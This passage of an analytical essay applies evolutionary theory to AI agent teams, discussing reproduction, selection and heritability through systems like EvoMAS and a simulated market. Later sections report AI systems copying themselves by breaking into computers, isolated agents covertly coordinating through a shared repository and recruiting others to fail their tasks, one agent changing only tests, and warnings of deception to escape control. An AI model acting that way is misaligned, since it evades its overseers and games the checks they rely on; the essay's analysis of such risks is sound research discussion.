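Groups need something more, since a group can gain members without reproducing. Godfrey-Smith uses three measures of how clearly a collective reproduces, all of them matters of degree:

- **Bottleneck:** how far each new collective starts from a narrow stage, such as a single cell.
- **Division of reproductive labour:** how far the collective leaves reproduction to some of its members, as an animal leaves it to its eggs and sperm.
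- **Integration:** how far the members depend on one another and work as a whole.

Humans score high on all three. A herd of buffalo that grows and then splits is a much weaker case, though Godfrey-Smith would not rule it out.

He also sorts reproducers by the machinery they use. A simple reproducer, such as a bacterium, uses its own. A collective reproducer has parts, such as the buffalo in a herd or the cells in a body, that can reproduce largely through their own resources. A scaffolded reproducer, such as a virus or a chromosome, is copied by something else or as part of a larger unit. "Scaffolded" means something different here than in the earlier ecological example, where the reeds in the pond gave the mats a life cycle but the bacteria still copied themselves.

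An agent team doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. It is a collective because it has members, but a person or a program writes the new team's configuration, whereas cells divide on their own. The team's reproduction is therefore scaffolded, which makes it more like a virus than a herd.

We can still apply the three measures to it, though they fit loosely. The configuration is a very narrow bottleneck, because a whole team is rebuilt from a few pages and a change to one sentence can affect every later run. The division of labour is extreme, because usually only the stored file, and none of the running agents, contributes to the next team. Integration varies from team to team. The repair team's reviewer is useless without a coder, whereas a team of nine agents that vote separately on an answer could lose one with little harm.

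The biologist David Queller, one of the reviewers, doubts that needing outside machinery makes something less Darwinian. Cowbirds lay their eggs in other birds' nests, figs need wasps to reproduce, and males rely heavily on the cellular machinery in the female's egg. Queller is probably right that all of these can still evolve. But outside copying affects what we can learn from counting offspring. If an engineer decides how many copies to make, the number depends on the engineer's needs and habits as well as the team's quality.

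### Five things that happen to agent teams

The table applies Griesemer's and Godfrey-Smith's tests to agent teams, which neither author discussed. It uses the strict reading of Griesemer.

| Event | Does material pass from parent to offspring? | Is there a new team with an identifiable parent team? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A configuration runs a second time | No | No | Repetition |
| An agent spawns helpers | No | No | Growth |
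| Someone copies and edits a configuration | No | Yes | Reproduction |
| A team splits in two | Arguably | Yes | Reproduction, but a weak case |
| Software assembles a team from a common pool | Arguably, from many teams | No | None of these |

We can count two simultaneous runs of the repair team as separate things, but the first isn't the parent of the second. If we cancelled the first run, the second would go ahead unchanged, because both come from the stored configuration. The answer would be different if the team ended every run by rewriting its own prompts and its owners saved the result as a new configuration. A run would then be one stage of a cycle like that of many ferns, in which the familiar leafy plant and a small, flat one produce each other.

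Suppose the coder starts four helpers to search the project's files and shuts them down when they finish. The team has seven agents for a few minutes and then three again. A herd also grows when calves are born, but it remains one herd. The helpers might count as the coder's own offspring, but they often have narrower instructions and can't start helpers themselves, so they are more like sterile body cells. Whether the team has reproduced depends on whether the new thing is itself a team. If the coder started a second planner, coder and reviewer, with their own configuration, and they kept working after the original team had stopped, this would resemble a strawberry plant producing new plants by runners. Godfrey-Smith is willing to count runners as reproduction if the new plants vary, differ in how many further plants they produce, and pass on their peculiarities.

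Copying a configuration and editing the copy is the clearest case of reproduction among the five, unless we insist on material overlap. The copy would count as offspring even without the edit. Godfrey-Smith points out, against biologists who count only genetically new individuals, that a bacterium that divides without mutating has still reproduced. The copy also counts if people make it. All the Red Delicious apple trees in the world derive from one tree in Iowa because growers kept propagating it.

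Exact copies may be growth rather than offspring, though, a problem botanists have long faced with plants that reproduce asexually. The biologist Daniel Janzen argued that all the dandelions descended asexually from one ancestor are parts of a single scattered individual, like a huge tree with no trunk. That seems wrong for dandelions that can mutate and spread separately, but it fits some software well. If a thousand servers hold the same configuration and take all their updates from one master file, no copy can diverge from the rest, so it makes more sense to count them as one team that has grown. They become a thousand teams once people can edit and copy each one separately.

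Copying a team also preserves its mixture of members, just as taking a cutting preserves the mixture of cells in the grape Pinot meunier. The vine's growing shoots have three layers of cells, only one of which carries a particular mutation. Growers have propagated it from cuttings for centuries, and every cutting includes all three layers. A mutated cell in a French vineyard is therefore more closely related to the mutated cells of a vine in New Zealand than to cells in the next layer of its own plant. Similarly, the reviewer in a copied team descends from the original reviewer, not from the coder it works with. We can trace descent separately for the team and for each member, and the two lines of descent will match only as long as people copy teams whole.

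A split is harder to judge, as when a team of six, with two agents in each role, divides into two teams of three. Godfrey-Smith counts fission as reproduction even though no parent survives it. A split also comes closest to passing Griesemer's strict test, because the new teams contain the old team's agents, along with their memory of earlier work. (Whether a running program is a material part of anything depends on how we describe it.) But there is no bottleneck, and no agent specialises in founding new teams. Each half of a buffalo herd can also grow by having calves and then split again, while a team of three can't split into two working teams until something adds agents. And if both planners went to one team and both reviewers to the other, the original team would have broken up rather than reproduced.

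### Teams that nobody's team produced

The last row of the table describes a common way to build teams. If a program has 20 planners, 50 coders and 30 reviewers and picks one of each for every task, it can form 30,000 different teams. A new team's planner may have come from one earlier team and its coder from another, but neither of those teams produced the new one.

Lichens can form with or without a parent lichen. Some grow from a fragment of an existing lichen that contains both fungus and alga. Others form when a fungal spore lands near a suitable alga, in which case the fungus has a parent but the lichen doesn't. The two lichens might look the same. Likewise, we couldn't tell from a finished AI agent team's design whether it had a parent team, and would need to know how it was formed.

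Ereshefsky and Pedroso (2013) think Godfrey-Smith's account is too restrictive about collectives of this kind. Their example is the biofilm, a community of microbes that often includes several species. Biofilms have repeatable life cycles, and the environment affects them as units. Ereshefsky and Pedroso regard them as good candidates for biological individuals even though they lack bottlenecks and parent-offspring relations. An agent team drawn from a common pool could also be an individual in that sense, and it might work together better than a team copied whole. But, like the groups in Wilson's model, it would have no parent team, so it wouldn't add to any team's collective fitness 2.

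A looser concept might avoid the difficulty. In 2022 Veigl, Suárez and Stencel proposed the "reconstitutor", a structure that reappears in every generation, whatever the cause. The pattern of planner, coder and reviewer would qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the idea too liberal, because it is hard to predict how such structures will evolve without knowing what passes from one generation to the next. That objection seems right for agent teams. The pattern may become more common because teams with it did well, or because someone wrote it into the program that assembles them. The agents in the pool can have offspring, so we could still count collective fitness 1.

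### A pool of configurations that branches

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMAS*, built a system in which team configurations clearly do have parents. They write a configuration as

*C* = (*G*, {*A*₁, …, *A*ₖ}, *V*in, *V*out)

Here *G* is a diagram of which agents pass their output to which others, with no loops allowed. Each *A* describes one agent by its base model, its prompt and its tools. *V*in and *V*out are the agents that receive the task and deliver the answer. The system starts with a pool of designs that people had already published, such as teams that debate an answer or take a majority vote. For each new task it then does the following:

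1. A language model, which Hu and colleagues call the meta-model, chooses several configurations from the pool and adapts them to the task.
2. The teams attempt the task, and another use of a language model, as judge, scores the results. The system subtracts a penalty for computing cost and time.
3. The meta-model reads the records of these attempts and produces a new configuration by mutation or crossover. The new team attempts the task and gets its own score.
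4. After a fixed number of such steps, the configuration with the highest score delivers the answer and joins the pool.

A mutation changes exactly one type of component in one parent, for example the prompts, the tools or the lines of communication. In crossover, the offspring takes its whole communication structure from one of two parents, and the meta-model fills each position with prompts, base models and tools from either. Suppose the first parent is a chain of planner, coder and reviewer, and the second is a pair of coders that report to a judge. An offspring might have the chain's structure, with a coder whose prompt came from the second parent.

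This passes Godfrey-Smith's test easily. The meta-model does the copying, so the reproduction is scaffolded, but we can tell which configurations each new one came from. Crossover leaves us a choice about how to count. Suppose a configuration has one mutated offspring, one crossed offspring that took its structure, and three more crossed offspring that took only some of its prompts. If we give each parent half the credit for a crossed offspring, it has 1 + 4 × ½ = 3 offspring. If we want to know how its communication structure is spreading, we should count only the offspring that inherited the structure. That includes one crossed offspring, and also the mutated one if the mutation left the structure unchanged, so the count is at most two. Because the structure always comes whole from a single parent, this trait has an unusually clear line of descent.

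The pool branches, so one configuration may give rise to several others while another gives rise to none. Second-kind selection needs this kind of difference. The pool is still an odd population by biological standards. The update rule adds configurations and never removes any, so when a configuration fails, it stays in the pool but the meta-model stops choosing it. The system also keeps a memory of what worked on earlier tasks and gives the meta-model up to three of these lessons at each step, so a new configuration can benefit from the experience of teams that are not its ancestors.

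On BBEH, a set of hard reasoning problems, the system scored 58.7%, compared with 48.2% for the best version of EvoAgent, a method that evolves single agents. Part of that gap came from letting the system choose a base model for each agent, since its best score was 52.8% when every agent used the same one. Hu and colleagues report that evolution within single tasks, with nothing carried over between them, beat all the methods they compared it with. Short family trees were therefore enough for much of the benefit, and the results are weaker evidence for what long lines of descent add.

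### One team after another

*Evolving Agent Teams* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) also uses the language of evolution, but its system is structured differently. The system writes and improves GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips and must be very fast. A supervisor agent watches a team of coding agents. When the team finishes, or at set intervals, the supervisor looks for the reason progress has slowed and designs the next team, changing its roles, its coordination or how it records what it learns. On one task, for instance, the second team gained a "Disciplinarian", which blocked the coder from falling back on an easier but slower method.

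All the teams share a growing file system that holds the code, a document of lessons learned, each team's reports and the supervisor's reasons for every redesign. On one kernel, which the language model DeepSeek-V3 uses when generating text, the supervisor tried more than 100 configurations. The final kernel ran on average 1.21 times as fast as the expert-written one in production use and was faster on 36 of 47 test workloads. With a smaller budget, the evolving team reached 0.74 times the expert speed, while a single coding agent with the same budget reached 0.51 times.

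Cao and colleagues say that their method uses "no population and no crossover". Each team has one predecessor and, apart from the last, one successor. Even if we call the successor an offspring, every team but the last has a collective fitness 2 of 1, whether it triples the kernel's speed or achieves nothing. Selection among the teams is therefore impossible, however much they improve.

Biologists call this kind of change transformational evolution, in which the things themselves change. They distinguish it from variational evolution, in which the mix of variants changes because some leave more descendants than others. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, makes a similar distinction for large AI systems that their developers keep retraining. He describes these systems as showing "persistence without descent", since improvements accumulate although nothing reproduces.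 This description fits Evolving Agent Teams better than the language of parents and offspring does, because the code, the records and the supervisor all continue while the roles change. Scoring a team that persists without offspring is a separate problem.

A small change would turn the line into a population. Someone could copy the whole file system after the fourth team and give the copies to two supervisors, which would probably design different fifth teams. The fourth team would then have two successors, and if this happened repeatedly, some teams could leave more successors than others. Cao and colleagues ran each setting of their main comparison twice and reported the better result, but they started both runs afresh, and the better run had no more successor teams than the worse one.

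### The recommendation that three teams ignored

A line of successors can also lose things that a copied configuration would keep. The DeepSeek kernel involves two large matrix multiplications, and the teams wanted both to use the chip's fastest matrix instructions. The third, fourth and fifth teams each tried independently to do this for the second multiplication and failed for the same underlying reason. The fourth team recommended a variant that keeps one of the inputs in registers, the small, very fast storage next to the chip's arithmetic units, but teams five, six and seven all ignored it. The sixth team even assigned an agent to work only on the second multiplication, and that agent's failure seemed to confirm that the approach couldn't work.

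The recommendation was in the fourth team's own report but not in the shared document of lessons. The supervisor noticed this after the seventh team and concluded that the records kept the results of individual experiments but not the strategic advice that connected them. It gave the eighth team a "Knowledge Integrator", introduced a document that combined all the earlier findings into a plan, and required every later team to read it. The eighth team got the variant to work in a separate test. The ninth built it into the kernel, and further tuning of the new design made the kernel 32% faster.

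In one sense the later teams had inherited everything, because they could all read the fourth team's report on disk. If the advice had been in the coder's prompt, and the supervisor had made each new team by copying the last one's configuration, the fifth team would have received it without anyone having to look for it. But copying would have passed on bad advice just as reliably. This is a single episode reported by the system's own developers. The supervisor changed the roles, the document and the reading rule all at once, so although the change worked, we can't tell whether the new document would have been enough without the new agent.

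## Which kind of selection acts on agent teams today?

Copying a team's configuration gives the team offspring, but selection acts on teams only if some leave more offspring than others because of how they differ. Developers often describe their systems as evolutionary without making clear what is under selection, but we can usually work it out in three steps:

1. Find what the system scores. It could be a single agent, a whole team, or something smaller, such as a prompt.
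2. Find what the system copies, with or without changes.
3. Find what it removes or passes over. An agent that stays on disk but that nobody ever copies again has no more descendants than a deleted one.

The second step does most to separate the two kinds of selection. Suppose that engineers own ten repair teams and want better ones.

| What the engineers score | What they copy | What is under selection |
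|---|---|---|
| Each agent on its own | The best agents | Single agents |
| Each team | The members of the best teams, mixed into new teams | Members, by first-kind selection |
| Each team | The configurations of the best teams | Teams, by second-kind selection |

First-kind selection can also occur if the engineers score each agent separately while it works in a team, because its team-mates can raise or lower its score, as a bullying hen lowers the egg counts of the rest of her flock. If the engineers rank the ten teams every week but never copy or retire anything based on the rankings, there is no selection.

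### A market of single agents

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation with all three steps. Twenty agents answered arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. They shared a base model and differed only in their system prompts (their standing instructions). Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, mistakes were free, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a short piece of text) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers removed it and added a new one, whose prompt was a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

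Accuracy began at 37% in both markets. It rose to 94% in the market where mistakes were expensive, since an agent had to get 80% of its answers right to break even. It fell to 10% in the market where tokens were expensive, because agents saved money by not writing out their working. One late prompt in that market began "You are a silent calculator". Nobody had told the agents the payment rules or how they were doing.

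Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version without selection, removing two random agents per round and copying random survivors. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, although the ten runs varied too much to rule out chance. Rewriting a prompt may tend to make an agent more careful, in which case part of the rise to 94% was not due to selection. The fall to 10% went against this tendency, so it is clearer evidence of selection. The agents never worked together, so selection acted only on single agents.

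### Groups that share experience but do not compete

Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, call a group of agents the "fundamental unit of evolution". Their system improves coding agents by letting them rewrite their own harnesses. It keeps an archive of every working agent so far and ranks them by

score = performance × √novelty

Performance is the share of coding tasks that the agent solves. Novelty measures how much the set of tasks it solves differs from the sets solved by the four agents most similar to it. In an invented example, an agent that solves 95% of the tasks with a novelty of 0.01 scores 0.95 × √0.01, or about 0.10. An agent that solves 72% with a novelty of 0.09 scores 0.72 × √0.09, or about 0.22, so it ranks higher.

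In the experiments, the two agents with the highest scores became the parents. They pooled their records, including earlier changes to their code and a log of an attempt at a task they had not solved. Each parent then studied the pool and changed a copy of its own code to produce one child. Each child entered the archive individually if it ran and could do basic coding. For the next round, the system again ranked all the agents individually, which meant it could separate the two children or pair one with a much older agent.

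By the three-step test, this is selection among single agents. The system scores agents one at a time, copies the code of one agent into one child, and passes over agents that rank low. It never compares one pair with another, so two mediocre agents that would help each other a lot have no advantage in becoming parents. Pairs also barely differ in collective fitness 2, because each produces a single pair of children, or less if a child doesn't work. The group matters in this system because new variants arise there. Two mating animals also produce variants together, but biologists don't usually say that selection acts on the couple.

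Sharing seems to help a lot. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, the best agent from the system with sharing solved 71.0% of the tasks, compared with 56.7% for a system that produced the same number of agents but in which each parent learned only from its own records. The best agent drew on 17 earlier agents, compared with 9 in the system without sharing. Weng and colleagues also tested repair by planting bugs in an agent's code. An agent with a sound partner fixed them in 1.4 rounds on average, while an agent working alone needed 5.

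That last result is compatible with a weak form of first-kind selection. A good partner can improve an agent's child, and a better child is more likely to become a parent. To detect the effect, we would have to compare agents of equal ability and see whether the ones with helpful partners left more descendants.

*The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) kept the same rule for choosing two parents but changed what the parents could learn from. In its method, Population-Centered Evolution, a program tallies the results of all earlier agents with records on a given task. A language model then compares their records and writes an observation of at most 60 words, which guides the next change to the parent's code. Of the 17 agents with records on one task, six had solved it, ten had submitted no changes, and one had changed only the tests. Before stopping, the child produced from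 this comparison checked whether it had made a change.

Agents that do badly in a first screening can't become parents, but their records still count as evidence. An agent with no descendants can therefore still influence the design of later agents, so its number of offspring is a poor measure of how much it contributed.

The new method scored 72.1% on SWE-bench Verified tasks, against 68.9% for Group-Evolving Agents with the same models, and 96.7% against 90.8% on a second set of coding exercises. Because both systems chose parents by the same rule, the improvement must have come from better information rather than higher-level selection. Selection among single agents was strong in both. In one long run of the new method, an early agent that solved 43 of 60 tasks was a parent of 30 of the 36 later children, even though other agents soon solved all 60. The novelty term probably explains this,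 since near-perfect agents solve almost the same tasks and so score low on novelty.

Yan and colleagues also found that, in one run of Group-Evolving Agents, the population as a whole solved nine more of the 60 tasks than its best agent did alone. Neither system uses this population-level measure to decide what to copy. If someone ran many such populations side by side and copied the ones that solved the most tasks, the populations themselves would be under second-kind selection.

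In EvoMAS, by contrast, Hu and colleagues score whole teams and use whole configurations as parents, so selection acts on configurations and is of the second kind.

### When agents do better in teams

Agents often achieve more together than alone, but that is not in itself selection on teams. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) gave a fixed team of three models several ways of organising a discussion. On five sets of mathematics and physics problems, the team averaged 66.7%, while its strongest member alone averaged 48.8%. Neither extra computation nor choosing well among the members' answers explains the whole gap. The strongest member reached only 58.7% with about as much computation as the team, and a perfect selector, which is right whenever any member working alone is right, would have scored 59.0%. On one problem that all three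 had got wrong, one model supplied the main idea but miscounted, another corrected the count, and the third checked the result.

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) tested identical agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. The agents in a team shared a log of findings and failures. A team of three solved games as often as the best of 13 independent agents, and a team of five did as well as the best of 33, so matching a team took roughly four to seven times as many agents without communication. The experiment used an older model because newer ones solve the games easily. Most of the gain came from a few of the 25 games. On one of them, all 64 attempts by single agents failed, but teams of five won 65% of the time.

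Other results are less favourable. Park and colleagues found that two communicating agents did no better than two independent ones on a set of command-line tasks without reliable feedback. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), more communication didn't bring higher scores, and teams built on the weakest of three models lost between 4.4 and 7.1 points. Most of the messages were status reports to a lead agent that would have received each worker's results anyway. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) reports that beyond the best team size, adding members to a team is worse than adding more teams. The best size varies widely. On one task, two teams of 50 both scored 100, while twenty teams of five didn't beat independent agents.

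These studies are relevant to one requirement of first-kind selection, that group membership affects how well an individual does, but they don't show that selection took place. If every agent gained equally from being in a team, all teams would be equally good and there would be nothing to select between. Even when teams differ, a higher score doesn't change the next generation unless somebody copies the better agents or teams more often. Park and colleagues' teams didn't copy anything from one trial to the next, and all the agents in a trial started out the same.

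Both studies involve selection, but it acts on things smaller than agents. Park and colleagues told each agent to adopt a team-mate's approach if it was clearly better, while keeping some variation of its own. Within a single run, the agents stayed the same while approaches had scores, spread by copying and could die out, so the approaches formed the Darwinian population.

Pappu and colleagues used selection to find ways of organising a discussion. Each "teamwork strategy" set out who took part in which phase, in what role and with what information. One team member studied earlier discussions and proposed changes to a strategy, and the whole team tried the new version on training problems. If it solved the problem it came from, the researchers tested it on five others. They kept up to ten strategies that solved different problems. Since the three models never changed, we can treat each strategy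 as a slightly different configuration of the same team, and the search as second-kind selection among these configurations. The search ended before the final tests, where the team ran every kept strategy on every problem, so no strategy could gain or lose offspring, however well it did.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In all of these systems, researchers decided what counted as success and controlled the copying. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels call this a "breeder" scenario in *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026). They contrast it with an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They predict in the abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, that selfish replication in an ecosystem will lead to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, as it does even in very simple systems.

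They don't regard breeding as safe either. Farmers have mostly bred animals for traits that don't affect how well people can control their reproduction, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might help it escape control. According to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the three also warn that imperfect control of reproduction favours whatever can evade it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

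The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in the Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and in July he published a shorter version of his argument in PNAS. He accepts that AI systems evolve in a minimal sense, but he thinks "everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction". Today people control AI systems' reproduction, and Boudry compares AI to domestic animals, which breeders can select for docility and obedience. In earlier work with Simon Friederich, he used Godfrey-Smith's framework to argue that evolution becomes less typically Darwinian as intelligent planners direct it more. They agreed that AI systems that reproduced without supervision could be a grave danger.

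In *Reply to Boudry*, which PNAS printed beside Boudry's commentary, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that people can judge increasingly complex AI only by its behaviour, so their tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They add that deception could give AI systems leverage over people, which the systems might use to gain the ability to replicate with heritable variation, and that this would turn breeding into an ecosystem. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in some cases by breaking into other computers. By the three-step test, this is copying with no sign yet of selection, and Müller and colleagues say that evolution didn't produce this ability to copy themselves.

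In *What Does AI Want?*, which continues the exchange on Substack, Boudry points out that dog breeders judged animals by appearance and behaviour for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. This shows that selecting on behaviour is still breeding, but the example doesn't address rare failures. One dangerous dog can do limited harm, whereas people might run a faulty configuration on thousands of machines before anyone sees it fail.

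Boudry also argues that deployed language models have nothing comparable to the "interests" of a moth's genes. The genes have no mind, but they have interests in his sense because their future numbers depend on whether the moth's disguise works. A deployed model's future propagation, he says, doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. This may be right about a model in a single conversation, but it isn't right about the prompts in Pilgrim and colleagues' market. The number of copies of each prompt depended directly on the behaviour it produced, even though the agents had no information about this. The same would hold for a team configuration that passed its owners' tests by misleading them, if the owners then copied it. So a breeder scenario can contain the feedback that Boudry describes. Breeders may also get a result they never wanted, as in the market, where the rule that made answers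 cheaper also made most of them wrong.

None of this makes today's agents feral, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The two sides seem to disagree mainly about how soon control might fail. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but say regulators can't apply it without measurable thresholds. The three steps could be part of such a measure. For each deployed system, a regulator could ask who sets the score, who can make copies, and who can remove them.

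An incident in July 2026 shows why these questions need separate answers. During security tests at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation used a shared software repository as a message board. Pappu and colleagues recount that one agent handed out hundreds of assignments and appointed recruiters to find others willing to risk failing their own tasks for the group's benefit. People had clearly lost control of how the agents behaved. But the collective did not reproduce. It only grew, by recruiting agents that were already running. The agents' willingness to fail for the group resembles the vervet monkey's alarm call. Whether that willingness would become more or less common depends on which agents developers copy. If they copy only those that complete their own tasks, selection would work against it.

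### Which count fits which scenario

In a breeder scenario, we should count whatever the breeder copies. If engineers copy whole configurations, collective fitness 2 is the natural measure, and their records will usually show which configuration came from which. If they mix agents from successful teams into new ones, collective fitness 1 is the better measure. For Group-Evolving Agents and Population-Centered Evolution, counting each agent's own children is enough for most purposes, because no lasting groups compete.

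Copying whole teams helps the breeder because the configuration fixes the number of planners, coders and reviewers, so a coder can't multiply at its team-mates' expense. This advantage disappears if engineers choose agents by their individual records. A coder might have an excellent record because it leaves the difficult repairs to others, and copying it into every team would be like breeding from the bullying hen.

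An open market would fall between the two scenarios. Thousands of customers might each copy the agents or teams they liked. Each customer would be a breeder, but nobody would set the criteria for the whole population. No single score would predict what customers copied, so we would have to count the copies.

In a full ecosystem, collective fitness 1 is the safer measure to start with, because an agent that can copy itself doesn't need to copy its team. It might fill the team's computers with its own copies, like the parasitic replicators in Koonin's protocells, and a count of teams would not reveal the problem until the team stopped working. The count of agents would need to continue after that, because an agent that ruins its team may do very well for a while, as a deadly strain of myxoma does before its rabbit dies. Collective fitness 2 would become informative once whole teams began to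 copy themselves.

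## Do agent teams pass on traits of the team?

If engineers copy only their best repair teams but the copies turn out no better than the average team, the parents have not passed on whatever made them good, however strict the selection was. Collective-level heritability is the extent to which offspring collectives inherit their parents' differences. We can measure it by plotting each offspring's score against its parent's and taking the slope of the best-fitting line. With a slope of 1, the offspring of a parent ten points above average also average ten points above, while with a slope of 0 they average no higher than the offspring of any other parent.

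The breeder's equation combines heritability with the strength of selection:

*R* = *h*²*S*

- *S* is the selection differential, the average score of the chosen parents minus the average of their whole generation.
- *h*² is the heritability. (The square is just part of the symbol.)
- *R* is the response, the average score of the offspring minus the average of the parents' whole generation.

Suppose a population of teams averages 50 points, the engineers copy teams that average 60, and the offspring average 53. Then *S* is 10, *R* is 3 and *h*² is 3/10, or 0.3. The other seven points of the parents' advantage came from luck or from something that copying did not preserve. At the same heritability, parents that average 20 points above the population would have offspring that average 6 points above it.

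The calculation goes wrong if something else changes between generations. If a new version of the base model had added five points to every team's score in the meantime, the offspring would average 58 and we would get a heritability of 0.8. To catch this mistake, the engineers could also copy some average teams and see whether those offspring improved too.

### Why resemblance is not enough

A fawn has four legs, like its mother, because of the genes it inherited. But the heritability of leg number in deer is about zero. Almost all deer have four legs. Most of those with three lost one in an accident, and their fawns don't inherit the loss.

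Teams that run on the same base model may share traits. If all ten of the engineers' teams apologise at the end of every report, their offspring probably will too. But each offspring resembles the other nine teams as closely as it resembles its parent, so copying one team more than another won't make apologies rarer. If the parents don't differ at all, the slope of offspring on parents can't be measured.

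Differences between base models create the opposite problem. If half the teams run on a strong model and half on a weak one, and every copy keeps its parent's model, the slope for scores could be close to 1. Selection would work very well, but it might only favor the better model, which a single agent could have passed on just as well. To find out whether teams pass on anything that depends on being a team, we need to compare teams that use the same models.

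### When colonies inherit better than cells

Lewontin expected populations to pass on their characteristics less faithfully than organisms do. Herron, Zamani-Dahaj and Ratcliff (2018), in *Trait heritability in major transitions*, found conditions under which the reverse is true. In their model, colonies reproduce asexually, all the cells in a colony are genetically identical, and every colony has the same number of cells. A colony's trait is a linear function of its cells' traits, such as their total or average size.

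Heritability here is the share of all variation that lies between genetically different clones. Let *A* be the variation between clones, *B* the variation between colonies of the same clone, and *C* the variation between cells of the same colony. Then, approximately,

heritability among cells = *A* / (*A* + *B* + *C*)

heritability among colonies = *A* / (*A* + *B*)

If *A* is 40% of the total, *B* is 10% and *C* is 50%, heritability is 0.4 among cells and 0.8 among colonies. It is higher among colonies because some cells are larger and others smaller than their genes would lead us to expect, and these differences largely cancel out within a colony. Heritability can't be lower among colonies than among cells, and the two are equal only if all the cells in each colony are alike.

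Herron and his co-authors then relaxed these conditions in simulations of 32-celled colonies, measuring size, diameter, swimming speed and the chance of surviving a predator. Heritability was higher for colonies than for cells in most cases. It could be lower when colonies lived in very different surroundings, because the surroundings affect all the cells of a colony in the same way and averaging can't remove the effect. Variation in cell number also lowered colony heritability. When the standard deviation of cell number was a quarter of the average, colony size was only about 55% as heritable as cell size.

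A team of nine identical agents that vote on an answer comes fairly close to these conditions, since one agent's unlucky mistake rarely changes the result. The repair team doesn't, because its members do different jobs. If the reviewer approves a broken repair, a good planner can't make up for the mistake. Herron and colleagues say that their result doesn't generalise to transitions that join unlike members, such as partners from different species. So some agent teams may have high heritability automatically, but we can't assume that all of them do.

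### What Muir's hens inherited

Muir's experiment with hens shows how large the response can be when a breeder selects whole groups. He began with a line of White Leghorns in 1982. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports that he housed each sire's family together in a cage and then kept or rejected the whole family.

| Yearly measure | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
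| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

The death rates are for the second and sixth generations. Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer, since survival doubled while the daily laying rate rose by about a third. Most of the improvement in survival had happened by the third generation. In the sixth, an unselected line kept one to a cage lost 9.1% of its hens, so the selected birds survived in shared cages about as well as unselected birds did alone. Muir kept no unselected birds in shared cages, so better conditions there may explain some of the improvement, though probably not most of such a large change.

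Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*, explain why selecting individual birds can fail. A hen's genes affect her own survival and also that of her cage-mates. Her total heritable effect in a cage of *n* birds is

total effect = direct effect + (*n* − 1) × effect on each cage-mate

Suppose a hen in a cage of nine has genes that add 20 days to her own life but take 5 days from each of the others. Her total effect on lifespan in the cage is 20 − 8 × 5 = −20 days. A breeder who looked only at each hen's own lifespan would favour her, and the next generation would die younger. Ellen and colleagues cite an experiment with *Tribolium* beetles in which individual selection for a larger population produced a smaller one.

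A cage's average includes both kinds of effect, so selecting cages by their average tends to favor hens with better total effects. This works well only if the hens in a cage are related, because otherwise the average is a poor measure of any one hen's total effect. If genes caused all the differences between cages, Ellen and colleagues' formula would give a correlation between the cage's average and a hen's total effect of 1/3 for nine unrelated hens and 1 for nine clones. The correlation for Muir's family groups would be somewhere in between.

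Engineers have an advantage over poultry breeders because exact copying also preserves benefits that depend on a particular combination of members. The chicks bred from a good cage are new birds in new combinations, but a copied repair team has the same reviewer working with the same coder.

### What a copied team can inherit

Most of what distinguishes one agent team from another is in its configuration.

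| Trait | How the offspring gets it | What can weaken the resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | The configuration lists them | A new task needs different roles |
| Prompts | Someone copies the text | A new base model follows the same words differently |
| Communication structure | The configuration describes it | Someone adds or removes an agent |
| Written memory | The offspring receives the files or access to them | No agent reads them, or they are out of date |
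| Base model | The configuration names it | The provider updates or withdraws it |

Randomness can affect every trait in the table. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same configuration can repair a fault in one run and fail in the next.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) treats inherited configurations as the counterpart of an organism's heritable characteristics. It compares improvements that agents learn and pass on to Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring inherit what their parents acquired during life. Written memory is an obvious way to pass on such improvements. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, finds that systems that improve by reflecting on their own work mostly store their gains in explicit, searchable memory. But later teams may not use what is stored, as when three of Cao and colleagues' teams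 ignored a recommendation. And if every team reads the same memory or uses the same skills, the benefit is not a heritable difference between teams.

In EvoMAS, mutations changed several of the traits in the table, in proportions that depended on the task. On reasoning tasks, Hu and colleagues report that about 51% of mutations changed prompts, 28% changed base models and 21% changed the communication structure. On tasks that had to be broken into parts, 42% changed the communication structure.

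Offspring may keep an advantage only if they inherit all the changes that produced it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, examined single agents whose harnesses had evolved. One had gained two main changes and solved 72.6% of a set of coding tasks, compared with 69.9% for the agent it started from. Adding only one of the changes to the starting agent lowered its score, to 69.1% or 68.0% depending on the change. A copy that inherited only one change might therefore do worse than an agent with neither.

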